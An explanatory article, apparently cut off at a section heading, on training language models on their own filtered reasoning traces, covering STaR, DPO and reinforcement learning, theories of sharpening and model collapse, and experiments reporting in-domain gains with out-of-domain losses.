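# Language models trained on their own reasoning: gains in the training domain, losses outside it

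## Training a model on its own reasoning, and testing it elsewhere

A large language model tends to do better at mathematics when it writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Human-written traces are expensive to collect, and since 2022 researchers have often used a cheaper source, the model itself. They have the model solve questions with known answers, discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and train the model on the rest. Training a model on text it generated is called self-training.

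Self-training usually raises a model's score on the kind of question it was trained on. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, reported that the same training lowered scores on other sets of mathematics questions. They attributed the drop to memorisation, meaning that the model had learned features of its training examples that do not help with new problems. Other experiments have found no such loss, or even a gain, and it is unclear whether the model's own text causes the harm.

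Yuan and colleagues call a model that improves in its training domain but gets worse outside it a "superficial self-improved reasoner". In this literature, "self-improvement" means the training loop described below. The same term is also used for AI systems carrying out AI research, which is a separate subject.

### One round of the loop

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), gave the loop its usual form, and *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline. The method requires a model, a set of questions with known final answers, and only a handful of worked solutions to show the model the format. In each round, the model generates solutions, a program discards those whose final answers don't match the known ones, and the researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on the rest. The improved model then generates the solutions for the next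 round.

Later studies mostly sample several solutions per question, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. The temperature setting controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. Yuan and colleagues sampled three solutions for each grade-school question and six for each competition question, at temperatures between 0.2 and 0.6.

One of the questions in their prompts runs roughly like this. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72. Suppose the model produces these three solutions, made up here for illustration:

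- Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24 clips in May. 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72.
- She sold half as many in May. Half of 48 is 24. The answer is 24.
- In May she sold half as many again, which is 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72.

The filter removes the solution that stops at 24. It keeps the one that misreads "half as many" as "half as many again", calculates that Natalia sold 72 clips in May alone, and then leaves out April. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer matches and the faulty solution enters the training set with the same status as the sound one. If the question were how many clips Natalia sold in May, the same misreading would give 72 instead of 24.

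Models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, print solutions by Mistral-7B, an open model, to a question about how many grams of chips a person can eat without exceeding 200 calories. The bag weighs 300 grams and holds 1,250 calories. One solution states that "each chip has 1250 calories" and still arrives at the correct 48 grams. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted right answers with unsound reasoning into six kinds. In one, an invalid step happens to give the right value, as when a solver reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value of x.

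*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) includes an early hand count of correct answers reached by bad reasoning. It covered 100 competition questions answered by a model with 62 billion parameters, and about 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. The share was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, so a filtered training set probably contains more of these solutions when its questions are harder for the model. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more solutions at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 produced more right answers with wrong reasoning and led to worse models. Their base model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and solved 3.1% of grade-school problems before training. A model that weak gets a large share of its right answers by luck, so this finding may apply less to the stronger models in later experiments.

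Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that such flawed solutions limit self-training, because a model can appear to be learning correct reasoning when it is only producing correct answers. The other models they tested, including GPT-4o, were poor at identifying the flawed solutions, so having a second model check the steps was not a workable fix at that time.

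The original STaR differs from most of the methods derived from it. The model made one attempt per question at low temperature. If it failed, it received the correct answer as a hint and wrote a justification, which went into the training set without the hint. Zelikman and colleagues added this step because the model otherwise stops solving new questions eventually, since questions it never gets right contribute nothing to its training. They also started every fine-tuning run from the original model to avoid overfitting. Wu and colleagues instead train first on the solutions that come with the dataset, then continue from the latest model each time. Restarting carries over only the training text from one round to the next, while continuing also accumulates changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Both approaches risk model collapse, a loss of quality or variety when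 models train repeatedly on model-written text.

STaR's gains were large for its time. GPT-J's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when Zelikman and colleagues trained it to give answers without reasoning steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, its score rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Nearly all of these scores come from test questions in the same dataset as the training questions, so they don't measure how the model's performance changed on anything else.

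### What the training rewards

The fine-tuning step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to give higher probability to a fixed set of example answers. Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the trace, $a$ for the final answer, $\tilde{D}$ for the filtered set and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities of a model with weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights that maximise

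$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,r,a)\sim\tilde{D}}\left[\log p_\theta(r,a\mid q)\right].$$

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In the Natalia solutions, nearly all the words belong to the trace, and the answer is one number at the end. SFT therefore mostly adjusts the likelihood of particular wordings and steps, and its objective has no term for whether a step follows logically from the previous one.

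Preference training works on pairs. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a correct solution $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ to the same question and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}\right).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. Wu and colleagues take both solutions in each pair from the model's own samples. For Natalia's clips, a solution ending in 72 would be paired with the one ending in 24. Training can therefore use the wrong answers that SFT discards. The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can shrink even while the correct solution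 becomes less probable, provided that the incorrect one's probability falls by a larger factor.

In reinforcement learning with checked answers there is no fixed set of examples. The current model keeps generating solutions, and each earns a reward of 1 if its final answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. Training raises the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r,\hat a)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q_i)}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat a=a_i)\right].$$

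Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates this objective. In the gradient of $J$, the term for each sampled solution with a wrong answer is multiplied by zero, so that solution contributes nothing, just as if STaR's filter had removed it. The methods differ in how recently the model wrote the text it trains on. STaR generates a batch once and takes many training steps on it, so by the end the model is learning from solutions that an earlier version of itself wrote. Reinforcement learning replaces the batch as the model changes. Text from the current model is called on-policy data.

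In these basic forms, all of the methods check only a solution's final answer. The faulty Natalia trace would pass SFT's filter, could serve as the preferred member of a DPO pair, and would earn full reward in reinforcement learning. Mang and colleagues make the more general point that rewarding only the answer reinforces shortcuts.

### Scoring with pass@k

Most results in this field are pass@k scores. A pass@k score is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample a larger number of answers $M$ to each question, count the correct ones, $c$, and average the following quantity over the questions:

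$$1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the M are all wrong. If two of a question's ten sampled answers are correct, the formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 20% for k = 1 and 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78% for k = 5. If none of a second question's ten answers is correct, it scores zero at any k. A test of these two questions has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@5 of about 39%. Researchers often skip the sampling for pass@1 and use a single answer at temperature zero, as Wu and colleagues do.

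A high pass@k shows that a model can produce a correct answer, though it may seldom do so. Wang and colleagues found that pass@k is also easier to inflate than pass@1, since one lucky answer among k is enough. The 62-billion-parameter model of 2022 reached 84.5% on competition mathematics at k = 256. On questions where most answers were wrong and only one was correct, the hand check found bad reasoning behind the correct answer in about 30% of cases. Mang and colleagues report a more extreme case in a four-billion-parameter model that they trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone. At k = 1,024, on a 2024 competition for strong school pupils, it scored 26.7% when they required sound reasoning as well as the right answer, about 31 points lower than when they checked only the answer.

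### What counts as elsewhere

Six sets of mathematics questions recur in these experiments.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic; 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing | A number |
| MATH | High-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty; 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing | A number or expression |
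| MAWPS | Simple word problems gathered from earlier collections | A number |
| SVAMP | Elementary word problems made by altering existing ones, to expose solvers that rely on surface cues | A number |
| ASDiv | Elementary-school word problems picked for variety of wording and type | A number |
| SAT-Math | Questions from the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test | One of several options |

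A test is in-domain if it draws on the same dataset or problem type as the training questions, and out-of-domain otherwise. Each study decides where that boundary lies. MATH is in-domain for the models that Yuan and colleagues trained on it, but out-of-domain for those that Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K. Zelikman and colleagues called sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers "out-of-distribution" for a model trained on sums of shorter numbers.

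The tests closest to GSM8K are other sets of word problems, such as MAWPS, SVAMP or ASDiv. Their arithmetic is no harder, but the phrasing and the mix of problem types differ. A drop in scores on these sets would be the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the model has learned to reason, because they require the skill it has just practised.

Harder mathematics is further from the training domain. Wu and colleagues train on GSM8K and test on the algebra problems in MATH, reporting results for the easiest and hardest levels as well as the total. The separate results are useful because gains on the easy problems alone can raise the average.

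A test can also differ from the training data in its answer format. A model trained on thousands of solutions that end in a bare number may end with a number even when the question asks for an option such as (c), and an automatic marker may then score a correct calculation as wrong. A drop on SAT-Math could therefore mean that the model has become worse at maths or worse at following the format, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Multiple-choice scores also include correct guesses. Zelikman and colleagues note that with five options a model is right about 20% of the time by chance, and that simple heuristics raise this to about 30% without any reasoning.

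The tests furthest from the training domain change the subject. Yuan and colleagues include MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in mathematics and the natural sciences that requires facts grade-school word problems don't. It changes the format as well as the subject, and SAT-Math likewise changes both format and difficulty. Few of the out-of-domain tests in use vary only one thing, and a drop on any of them could have several explanations.

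## How repeated self-training narrows what a model produces

A model that relies on one way of solving its training problems may do badly on problems that need a different one. Several theories, based on different assumptions, predict that repeated self-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer and fewer solutions. Two small calculations show where this narrowing can come from.

### Two calculations

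Suppose a model answers a word problem with one of three fixed texts: a correct solution that sets up an equation (probability 0.5), a correct solution that tries out values (0.2), or a wrong answer (0.3). Filtering removes the wrong answer, so a model that reproduces the filtered set exactly uses the equation 71% of the time and trial values 29% of the time. Its accuracy has risen from 70% to 100%, but the ratio between the two methods is still 2.5 to 1, and further rounds don't change it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*: of all the models that never answer wrongly, the closest to the original is the one that keeps the relative probabilities of the original's correct answers.

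Suppose the researchers sample at temperature 0.5. This approximately squares the probability of each whole solution and rescales the results to sum to one. (Temperature actually applies to one word at a time, which gives the same result only in simple cases.) Before rescaling, the two correct methods now have weights of 0.25 and 0.04, a ratio of 6.25 to 1. If the next model learns that ratio and the researchers sample from it at the same temperature, the ratio becomes about 39 to 1, and trial values account for 2.5% of the correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues used temperatures as low as 0.2, which on this approximation raises probabilities to the fifth power and gives a ratio of about 98 to 1 after a single round. This narrowing comes from how the researchers sample, not from the answer check, so they can also counter it by changing how they sample. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for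 Self-Training* (2026) does this by sampling for varied approaches.

Self-training also shifts the training set toward easier questions. If the model samples six solutions per question, a question it solves 90% of the time yields 5.4 correct solutions on average, while one it solves 10% of the time yields 0.6. The harder question has a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of yielding no correct solutions and dropping out of the training set. *DART-Math* (2024) found this pattern in a public dataset built by sampling and filtering solutions to the MATH training questions. More than half of the hardest questions had no solution in the dataset, and the hardest level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, although it was the largest level in the original set.

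Drawing more samples would recover many of the hard questions, but the training objective also gives them little weight. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) attributes STaR's neglect of hard questions to its objective, which is to maximise the average probability of a right answer. Under this objective, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 on a hard question counts as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 on an easy one. If training maximised the logarithm of the probability instead, the improvement on the hard question would count about six times as much as the improvement on the easy one.

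### How training treats two correct solutions

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers depends only on the total probability of all correct solutions. A model that always uses one correct method therefore earns the same reward as a model that alternates between two. Whether the model keeps its variety depends on how training proceeds.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, derive that route for three methods. They model training as a continuous flow of probability between solutions and track the ratio between $p_a$ and $p_b$, the probabilities of two correct solutions. In the table, $\rho$ is the total probability of correct solutions and $g$ is a decreasing function. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning method that scores each solution against others sampled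 for the same question.

| Method | Rate of change of $\log(p_a/p_b)$ | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | $(p_a-p_b)/\rho$ | The more common solution takes over |
| GRPO | about 0 | The ratio holds on average but drifts with sampling noise |
| DPO | $g(\log p_a)-g(\log p_b)$ | The two become equally likely |

The result for STaR conflicts with the first calculation, in which filtering did not change the ratio, because the two analyses model the fitting step differently. In the calculation, the new model matches the filtered set exactly and then stops changing. In the flow, a correct solution's growth rate rises with its share of the correct probability, so any lead keeps widening. A real training run matches neither description exactly, and we can't tell from the theory which is closer.

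According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), GRPO keeps the ratio between the probabilities of correct solutions fixed under the update equation that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use. The ratio does not stay fixed under ordinary gradient steps on a model whose outputs pass through a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). In the word problem, an ordinary step raises each correct solution's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score for using an equation rises two and a half times as fast as the score for trying values, and the gap widens.

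DPO's tendency to equalise probabilities may preserve less variety than it seems to, because it acts on individual texts rather than methods. If the model can word the equation method in a hundred ways and the trial-values method in two, making all 102 texts equally likely gives the trial-values method only about 2% of the total probability.

Kruszewski and colleagues explain the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the kind of error that each penalises. Fine-tuning on filtered samples heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a correct solution that the original model produced. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model mainly penalises giving probability to solutions that are unlikely under the target, and penalises omissions only lightly. Suppose a model always uses the equation, while the target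 uses it 71% of the time. The measure behind fine-tuning gives the model an infinite penalty, and the one behind reinforcement learning gives it about 0.34. Both measures are zero when the model matches the target, so the difference matters only because training falls short of the target in practice. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also reports a formal proof that reinforcement learning reduces variety.

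### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) studies self-training with no answer key. The model scores its own solutions, and in the paper's theorems the score is the log-probability that the original model assigns to the whole solution. The SFT version samples $N$ solutions to each question and trains the model on the most probable one. The paper calls a model "sharpened" if, on nearly all questions, it puts nearly all its probability on the solution that was most probable under the original model. This training is therefore meant to narrow what the model produces. In the word problem, a sharpened model would set up an equation almost every time.

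They also analyse a reinforcement learning version with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the original model. Its best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of solution $y$ to question $x$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the squaring in the example, and a weaker penalty gives a higher power.

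The guarantee for the SFT version has two conditions. One is that the model must be able to represent the distribution of the solutions picked for training. The other, called coverage, is that the original model must already give its most likely solution a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging one over that probability across questions:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

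For the word problem alone, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 2, and for a question whose most likely solution has probability 0.001, it is 1,000. They prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of questions on which sharpening may fail, and that in the worst case no method that draws a fixed number of samples per question and reads their probabilities can do much better. A variant that decides question by question how many samples to draw avoids this limit, and the number of samples it needs grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. Reinforcement learning that explores unlikely solutions can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only under further conditions on the model.

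Neither theorem shows that the most likely solution is correct. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption on several models and tasks. Correct solutions tended to be more probable than incorrect ones in every pairing of model and task they examined. Training on the most probable of 50 samples raised the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K, relative to its accuracy at temperature zero. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run. The assumption sometimes failed. With some models, choosing from more samples lowered accuracy, in one case because the most probable solutions were short ones that left out the reasoning.

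When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the error more common. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes the same risk in training that selects solutions without an answer key, where repeated selection makes correct alternatives harder to recover.

Huang and colleagues argue from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, that a model can't create information by processing its own output. Self-training can still raise scores because finding a model's most probable solution is computationally hard, and the trained model produces in one attempt what previously took many samples. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a related account, in which improvement depends on how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them.

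This limit applies strictly only to training without outside feedback. STaR's answer key adds information about which of the model's solutions to trust, but it can only select from solutions the model produces. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a smaller and older model than GPT-J, couldn't get started even on arithmetic. *RL-STaR* (2024) proves that a simplified form of STaR converges if the starting model does better than a random one. In its toy case of two reasoning steps with two options each, faulty traces become rarer each round. This result is more hopeful than the faulty solution to Natalia's clips, but the toy case is far simpler than a word problem.

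### Model collapse, and keeping the old data

Variety can also disappear when nothing favours the more probable solutions. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases in the original data disappear first, and later models may retain very little variety. They attribute this mainly to each generation learning from a finite sample, but also to limits on what a model can represent and flaws in the training procedure.

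The simplest argument assumes that each model reproduces its training sample exactly and that the next model learns only from fresh output. An outcome missing from one sample can then never return. The process stops only when all outputs are the same, and the chance that a given outcome is the one left equals its original probability. In the filtered word problem, there is a 71% chance that only the equation would eventually remain and a 29% chance that only trial values would. Sampling error can therefore eliminate the more common method, but sharpening never does.

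Under this argument, collapse is certain only in the long run. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in simple distributions, the time a model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. Self-training often uses only a few samples per question, so a rare method could disappear from one question's solutions almost immediately. Six samples from the original model include no solution by trial values 26% of the time. But the same method may appear in solutions to thousands of other questions, and a model that has learned it from those need not lose it.

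Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and then on its own output. Over the generations, the model got worse at predicting the original text, though only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data. They generated the text by beam search, which looks for high-probability sequences, so the experiment combined sampling error with something close to sharpening. They did not filter the output for correctness.

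Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most of this work throws away the old data in each round. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it in linear regression, where exact answers are possible. With $d$ input variables, $T$ data points per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test error after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n\quad\text{(replacing)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\quad\text{(accumulating)}.$$

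The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first round's if the data is replaced and 1.55 times if it is accumulated. Round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so the effect of its noise on the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. The models' error rose when the data was replaced, and rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0, but it stayed level or fell when the data was accumulated.

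Accumulating data, which means adding generated data to the earlier training data instead of replacing it, has stronger support as a way to limit error than as a way to preserve variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, and note that other researchers use the word for a loss of variety. In their experiment with images of faces, accumulation slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Accumulation can also produce a final model that is worse than one trained on real data alone, according to a finding cited in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

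Accumulation is a poor remedy for STaR because it depends on keeping the original human data in the mix, and STaR starts with only a handful of human-written solutions. STaR instead relies on checking answers for correctness, which neither theory includes. The check prevents wrong answers from building up, but it doesn't bring back a correct method that has dropped out of the samples.

### Bounds on reasoning outside the training data

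None of these theories covers questions of a new kind. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, do, for problems that combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. They treat a solution of $T$ steps as $T$ uses of the same step-predictor and prove that

$$R_{\text{task}}\le\frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i.$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the expected loss on the final answer, $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ when the earlier steps are right, $k$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a step, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on a single token. A model that has learned each step well enough can therefore solve combinations of steps it has never seen, if the written text contains all the information required for the next step.

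Their experiments with Qwen3-4B, an open model, fit this account. After training on chains of three symbol-manipulation steps, the model solved 79% of nine-step problems when it wrote out the steps and 5% when it didn't. The bound is loose. The loss can't exceed $B$ anyway, so with steps of 20 tokens the bound is informative only if the step losses sum to less than about 0.035.

When the reasoning steps in the training data differ from those the new task needs, Liang and colleagues' upper bound on the error gains a term for the mismatch at each step. Self-training could plausibly increase that mismatch, since its solutions come mainly from easier questions and may favour one method. But their analysis excludes training on selected or rewarded solutions, and a higher upper bound doesn't mean that the error itself has risen.

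### From narrower output to lower scores elsewhere

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar write that a model with a single reasoning template "will inevitably fail" under new conditions. They give this as a reason to care about variety, but their theorems don't establish it. The word problem shows why it doesn't follow. Suppose that on a new test the equation method solves 60% of the questions and trial values solve the other 40%. A model that still uses the equation 71% of the time and trial values 29% of the time gets 54% right in one attempt, while a model that has narrowed to the equation gets 60%. With many attempts per question, the mixed model approaches 100% and the narrow one stays at 60%. If trial values instead solved 60% of the questions and the equation solved the other 40%, narrowing to the equation would lower the single-attempt score from 46% to 40%.

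Narrowing can therefore raise pass@1 in a new domain while lowering pass@k. The effect on pass@1 depends on whether the method the model keeps transfers well. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) offers one of the few theories of which method a model keeps. It predicts that reinforcement learning favours correct strategies that work on many questions, such as brute computation, over correct strategies that are harder and specific to one field. A model trained this way might do better on ordinary word problems from another dataset and worse on a specialised subject.

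Most of these theories also treat each question as if the model learned its solutions separately from those to other questions. In a real model, fine-tuning on one kind of question changes weights that the model uses for all the others, so its accuracy elsewhere can fall even if its solutions stay as varied.

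## Experiments that found losses outside the training domain

In theory, a model that narrows to fewer solutions could do better or worse on new kinds of question. Two studies tested this. Wu and colleagues trained models on grade-school word problems and tested them on competition algebra, which is harder. Yuan and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions and on word problems that were mostly no harder than the training questions. Both studies report that self-training raised scores in the training domain and lowered them elsewhere, though neither found this for every model and method.

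| | Wu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, with one further run on Llama2-70B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B |
| Training | SFT, DPO, or the two in alternation | SFT |
| Starting point for comparisons | The model after one round on the dataset's own solutions | The original model |
| Solutions sampled per question | 50 | 3 for GSM8K, 6 for MATH |
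| Sampling temperature | 0.75 | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Rounds | 5, the last 4 on the model's own solutions | 3 |
| SFT learning rate | 0.00001 for Llama2-7B; 0.000002 for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B | 0.00002 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In both studies, each round of SFT made three passes over the training set.

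What counts as a "loss" depends on which model is used for comparison. Wu and colleagues compare later models with one that has already learned from the dataset's own solutions, so their results isolate the effect of training on the model's own text but don't show whether the final model is worse than the original. Yuan and colleagues compare with the original model, so the changes they measure also include whatever a model gains or loses when it is first fine-tuned, such as a fixed way of ending its answers.

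### Higher scores on problems already within reach

Wu and colleagues used four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. Every model scored higher in its best later round than in its first, on every dataset and with all three training methods. These are the GSM8K results, in per cent.

| Model | After round one | Best with SFT | Best with DPO | Best with alternation |
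|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |

Each "best" score is from the round that scored highest on the test questions, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Accuracy levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. Gains on MBPP were small, in one case 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test problems.

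Some of the MATH gains are also uncertain. A table in the July 2024 version of the paper by Wu and colleagues lists Mistral-7B's score after the first round as 11.56%, but the gains printed in the 2025 conference version imply 13.88%, so SFT added either 3.8 points or 1.5. For the two Llama models, the conference version lists SFT gains on MATH of 5.02 and 6.7 points, but the first-round scores in the July table imply gains of 2.2 and 3.4.

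No training method was best in every case. Wu and colleagues suggest that the best choice depends on "correct answer coverage", the average share of the first-round model's sampled answers that are correct. SFT should do best when coverage is 0.5 or lower, and DPO or alternation when it is higher. Eleven of their twelve pairings of model and dataset fit this rule. The exception is Mistral-7B on MATH, where alternation reached 17.6% and SFT 15.4%, even though coverage was only 0.143. Some coverage figures are also hard to explain. For example, Llama2-7B has a coverage of 0.539 on MBPP, although it solved only 19% of those problems at temperature zero, and random sampling doesn't normally make a model so much more accurate.

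A rise in accuracy could mean that the model has learned to solve problems that were previously beyond it. To test this, Wu and colleagues took Mistral-7B and collected the test problems that a later model solved at temperature zero and the first-round model did not. With $M_t$ for the model after round $t$, $x$ for a problem and $y$ for its correct answer, the set is

$$\mathrm{IS}(t)=\{x\in D_{\text{test}} : M_t(x)=y \text{ and } M_1(x)\neq y\}.$$

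They then gave the first-round model between 2 and 64 attempts at each of these problems, at a temperature of 0.75. The share it solved at least once rose quickly with the number of attempts and came close to 100%. They concluded that the later rounds added hardly any new problem-solving ability, and mainly made the model more likely to give a correct answer it could already produce. This fits the sharpening theory of Huang and colleagues, in which self-training lets a model produce in one attempt what previously took many.

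This result is weaker evidence when a model can easily reach a right answer by luck. A problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64, and a problem that it solves in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance. A success rate near 100% therefore means that the first-round model usually had at least a few per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. This is informative for GSM8K and MATH, where the answers are numbers or expressions and a blind guess is rarely right. A near-perfect score on CommonsenseQA provides almost no information about the model, because each question has five options and random guessing would succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time, and almost always in 64.

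The test also leaves out problems that the first-round model solved and the later one didn't. If training the model on its own solutions had made it lose a method that some problems need, the test would exclude those problems.

### Less varied solutions

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied Mistral-7B's solutions were after each round. They sampled 50 solutions per problem, separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones, and applied three measures:

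- Distinct n-grams is the number of different word sequences divided by the total number of sequences, averaged over lengths of one to five words. It measures variety of wording.
- Sentence-BERT diversity uses a separate model to turn each solution into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors.
- Distinct equations is the number of different equations in the solutions divided by the total number of equations. Wu and colleagues introduced it to measure variety of mathematical approach, and used it only on GSM8K.

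All three measures fell over the rounds with every training method, for both correct and incorrect solutions. DPO kept slightly more variety than SFT by the Sentence-BERT measure.

Part of the fall among correct solutions may come from the way two of the measures, distinct equations and distinct n-grams, work. A model that answers correctly more often will score lower on both, even if its way of solving problems hasn't changed. Suppose that each solution contains one equation, picked at random from ten possibilities. Ten correct solutions will contain about 6.5 different equations on average, a score of 65%, while forty will contain about 9.9, a score of 25%.

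This can't explain the whole result. As accuracy rises, there are fewer incorrect solutions, which should raise their scores, but their scores fell too. The average similarity between pairs also doesn't depend on the number of solutions in this way. The model's output probably did narrow, though by less than the two ratios suggest.

The sampling settings would have contributed to the narrowing. On the earlier approximation, a temperature of 0.75 turns a ratio of 2.5 to 1 between two methods into about 3.4 to 1 after one round. Wu and colleagues also excluded the least likely words that made up the last 5% of the probability at each step, so solutions that depend on an unusual word could not enter the training set.

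### From word problems to algebra

For the algebra test, Wu and colleagues used the Mistral-7B models trained on GSM8K. Besides overall accuracy, they report "group disparity", which compares the easiest level with the hardest:

$$\text{Group disparity}=\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1}-\text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}.$$

Overall accuracy on algebra fell over the rounds with SFT alone and with SFT and DPO in alternation, but rose with DPO alone. Group disparity grew with all three methods.

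The losses from SFT are the clearest evidence of harm in this study. All the models compared had first been trained on GSM8K's own solutions, so the decline came from the later rounds of training on self-generated text. But the result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the outcome varies by chance.

In their view, DPO's gain in overall accuracy comes from easy problems, "at the expense of solving more complex ones". A wider disparity doesn't establish that the model got worse at the harder problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, group disparity would grow from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model had improved on both. Only a fall in the level 5 score would show that the model had become worse at hard problems.

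Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may limit performance on new kinds of problem. Their results support this only weakly, because DPO also reduced variety but improved transfer to algebra. If variety were the main factor, the small difference in variety between DPO and SFT would have to explain why DPO improved transfer and SFT reduced it. Alternatively, SFT may have reduced both variety and transfer without one causing the other.

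Wu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama2-70B, on GSM8K by alternating SFT and DPO, the method that had lowered Mistral-7B's algebra score. The variety of its outputs fell again, and the first-round model could still solve most of the "newly solved" problems if given enough attempts. But accuracy on MATH rose over the rounds, by no more than about three points. They conjecture that the ability to generalise emerges as models get larger.

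The 70B model also differed from the smaller ones in how it was trained. To save computing power, the researchers trained it with quantized low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, while they updated all the weights in the smaller models. Restricting the changes might by itself protect abilities the model already had, so a fair test of size would train the smaller models with LoRA as well.

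### One round on the model's own solutions

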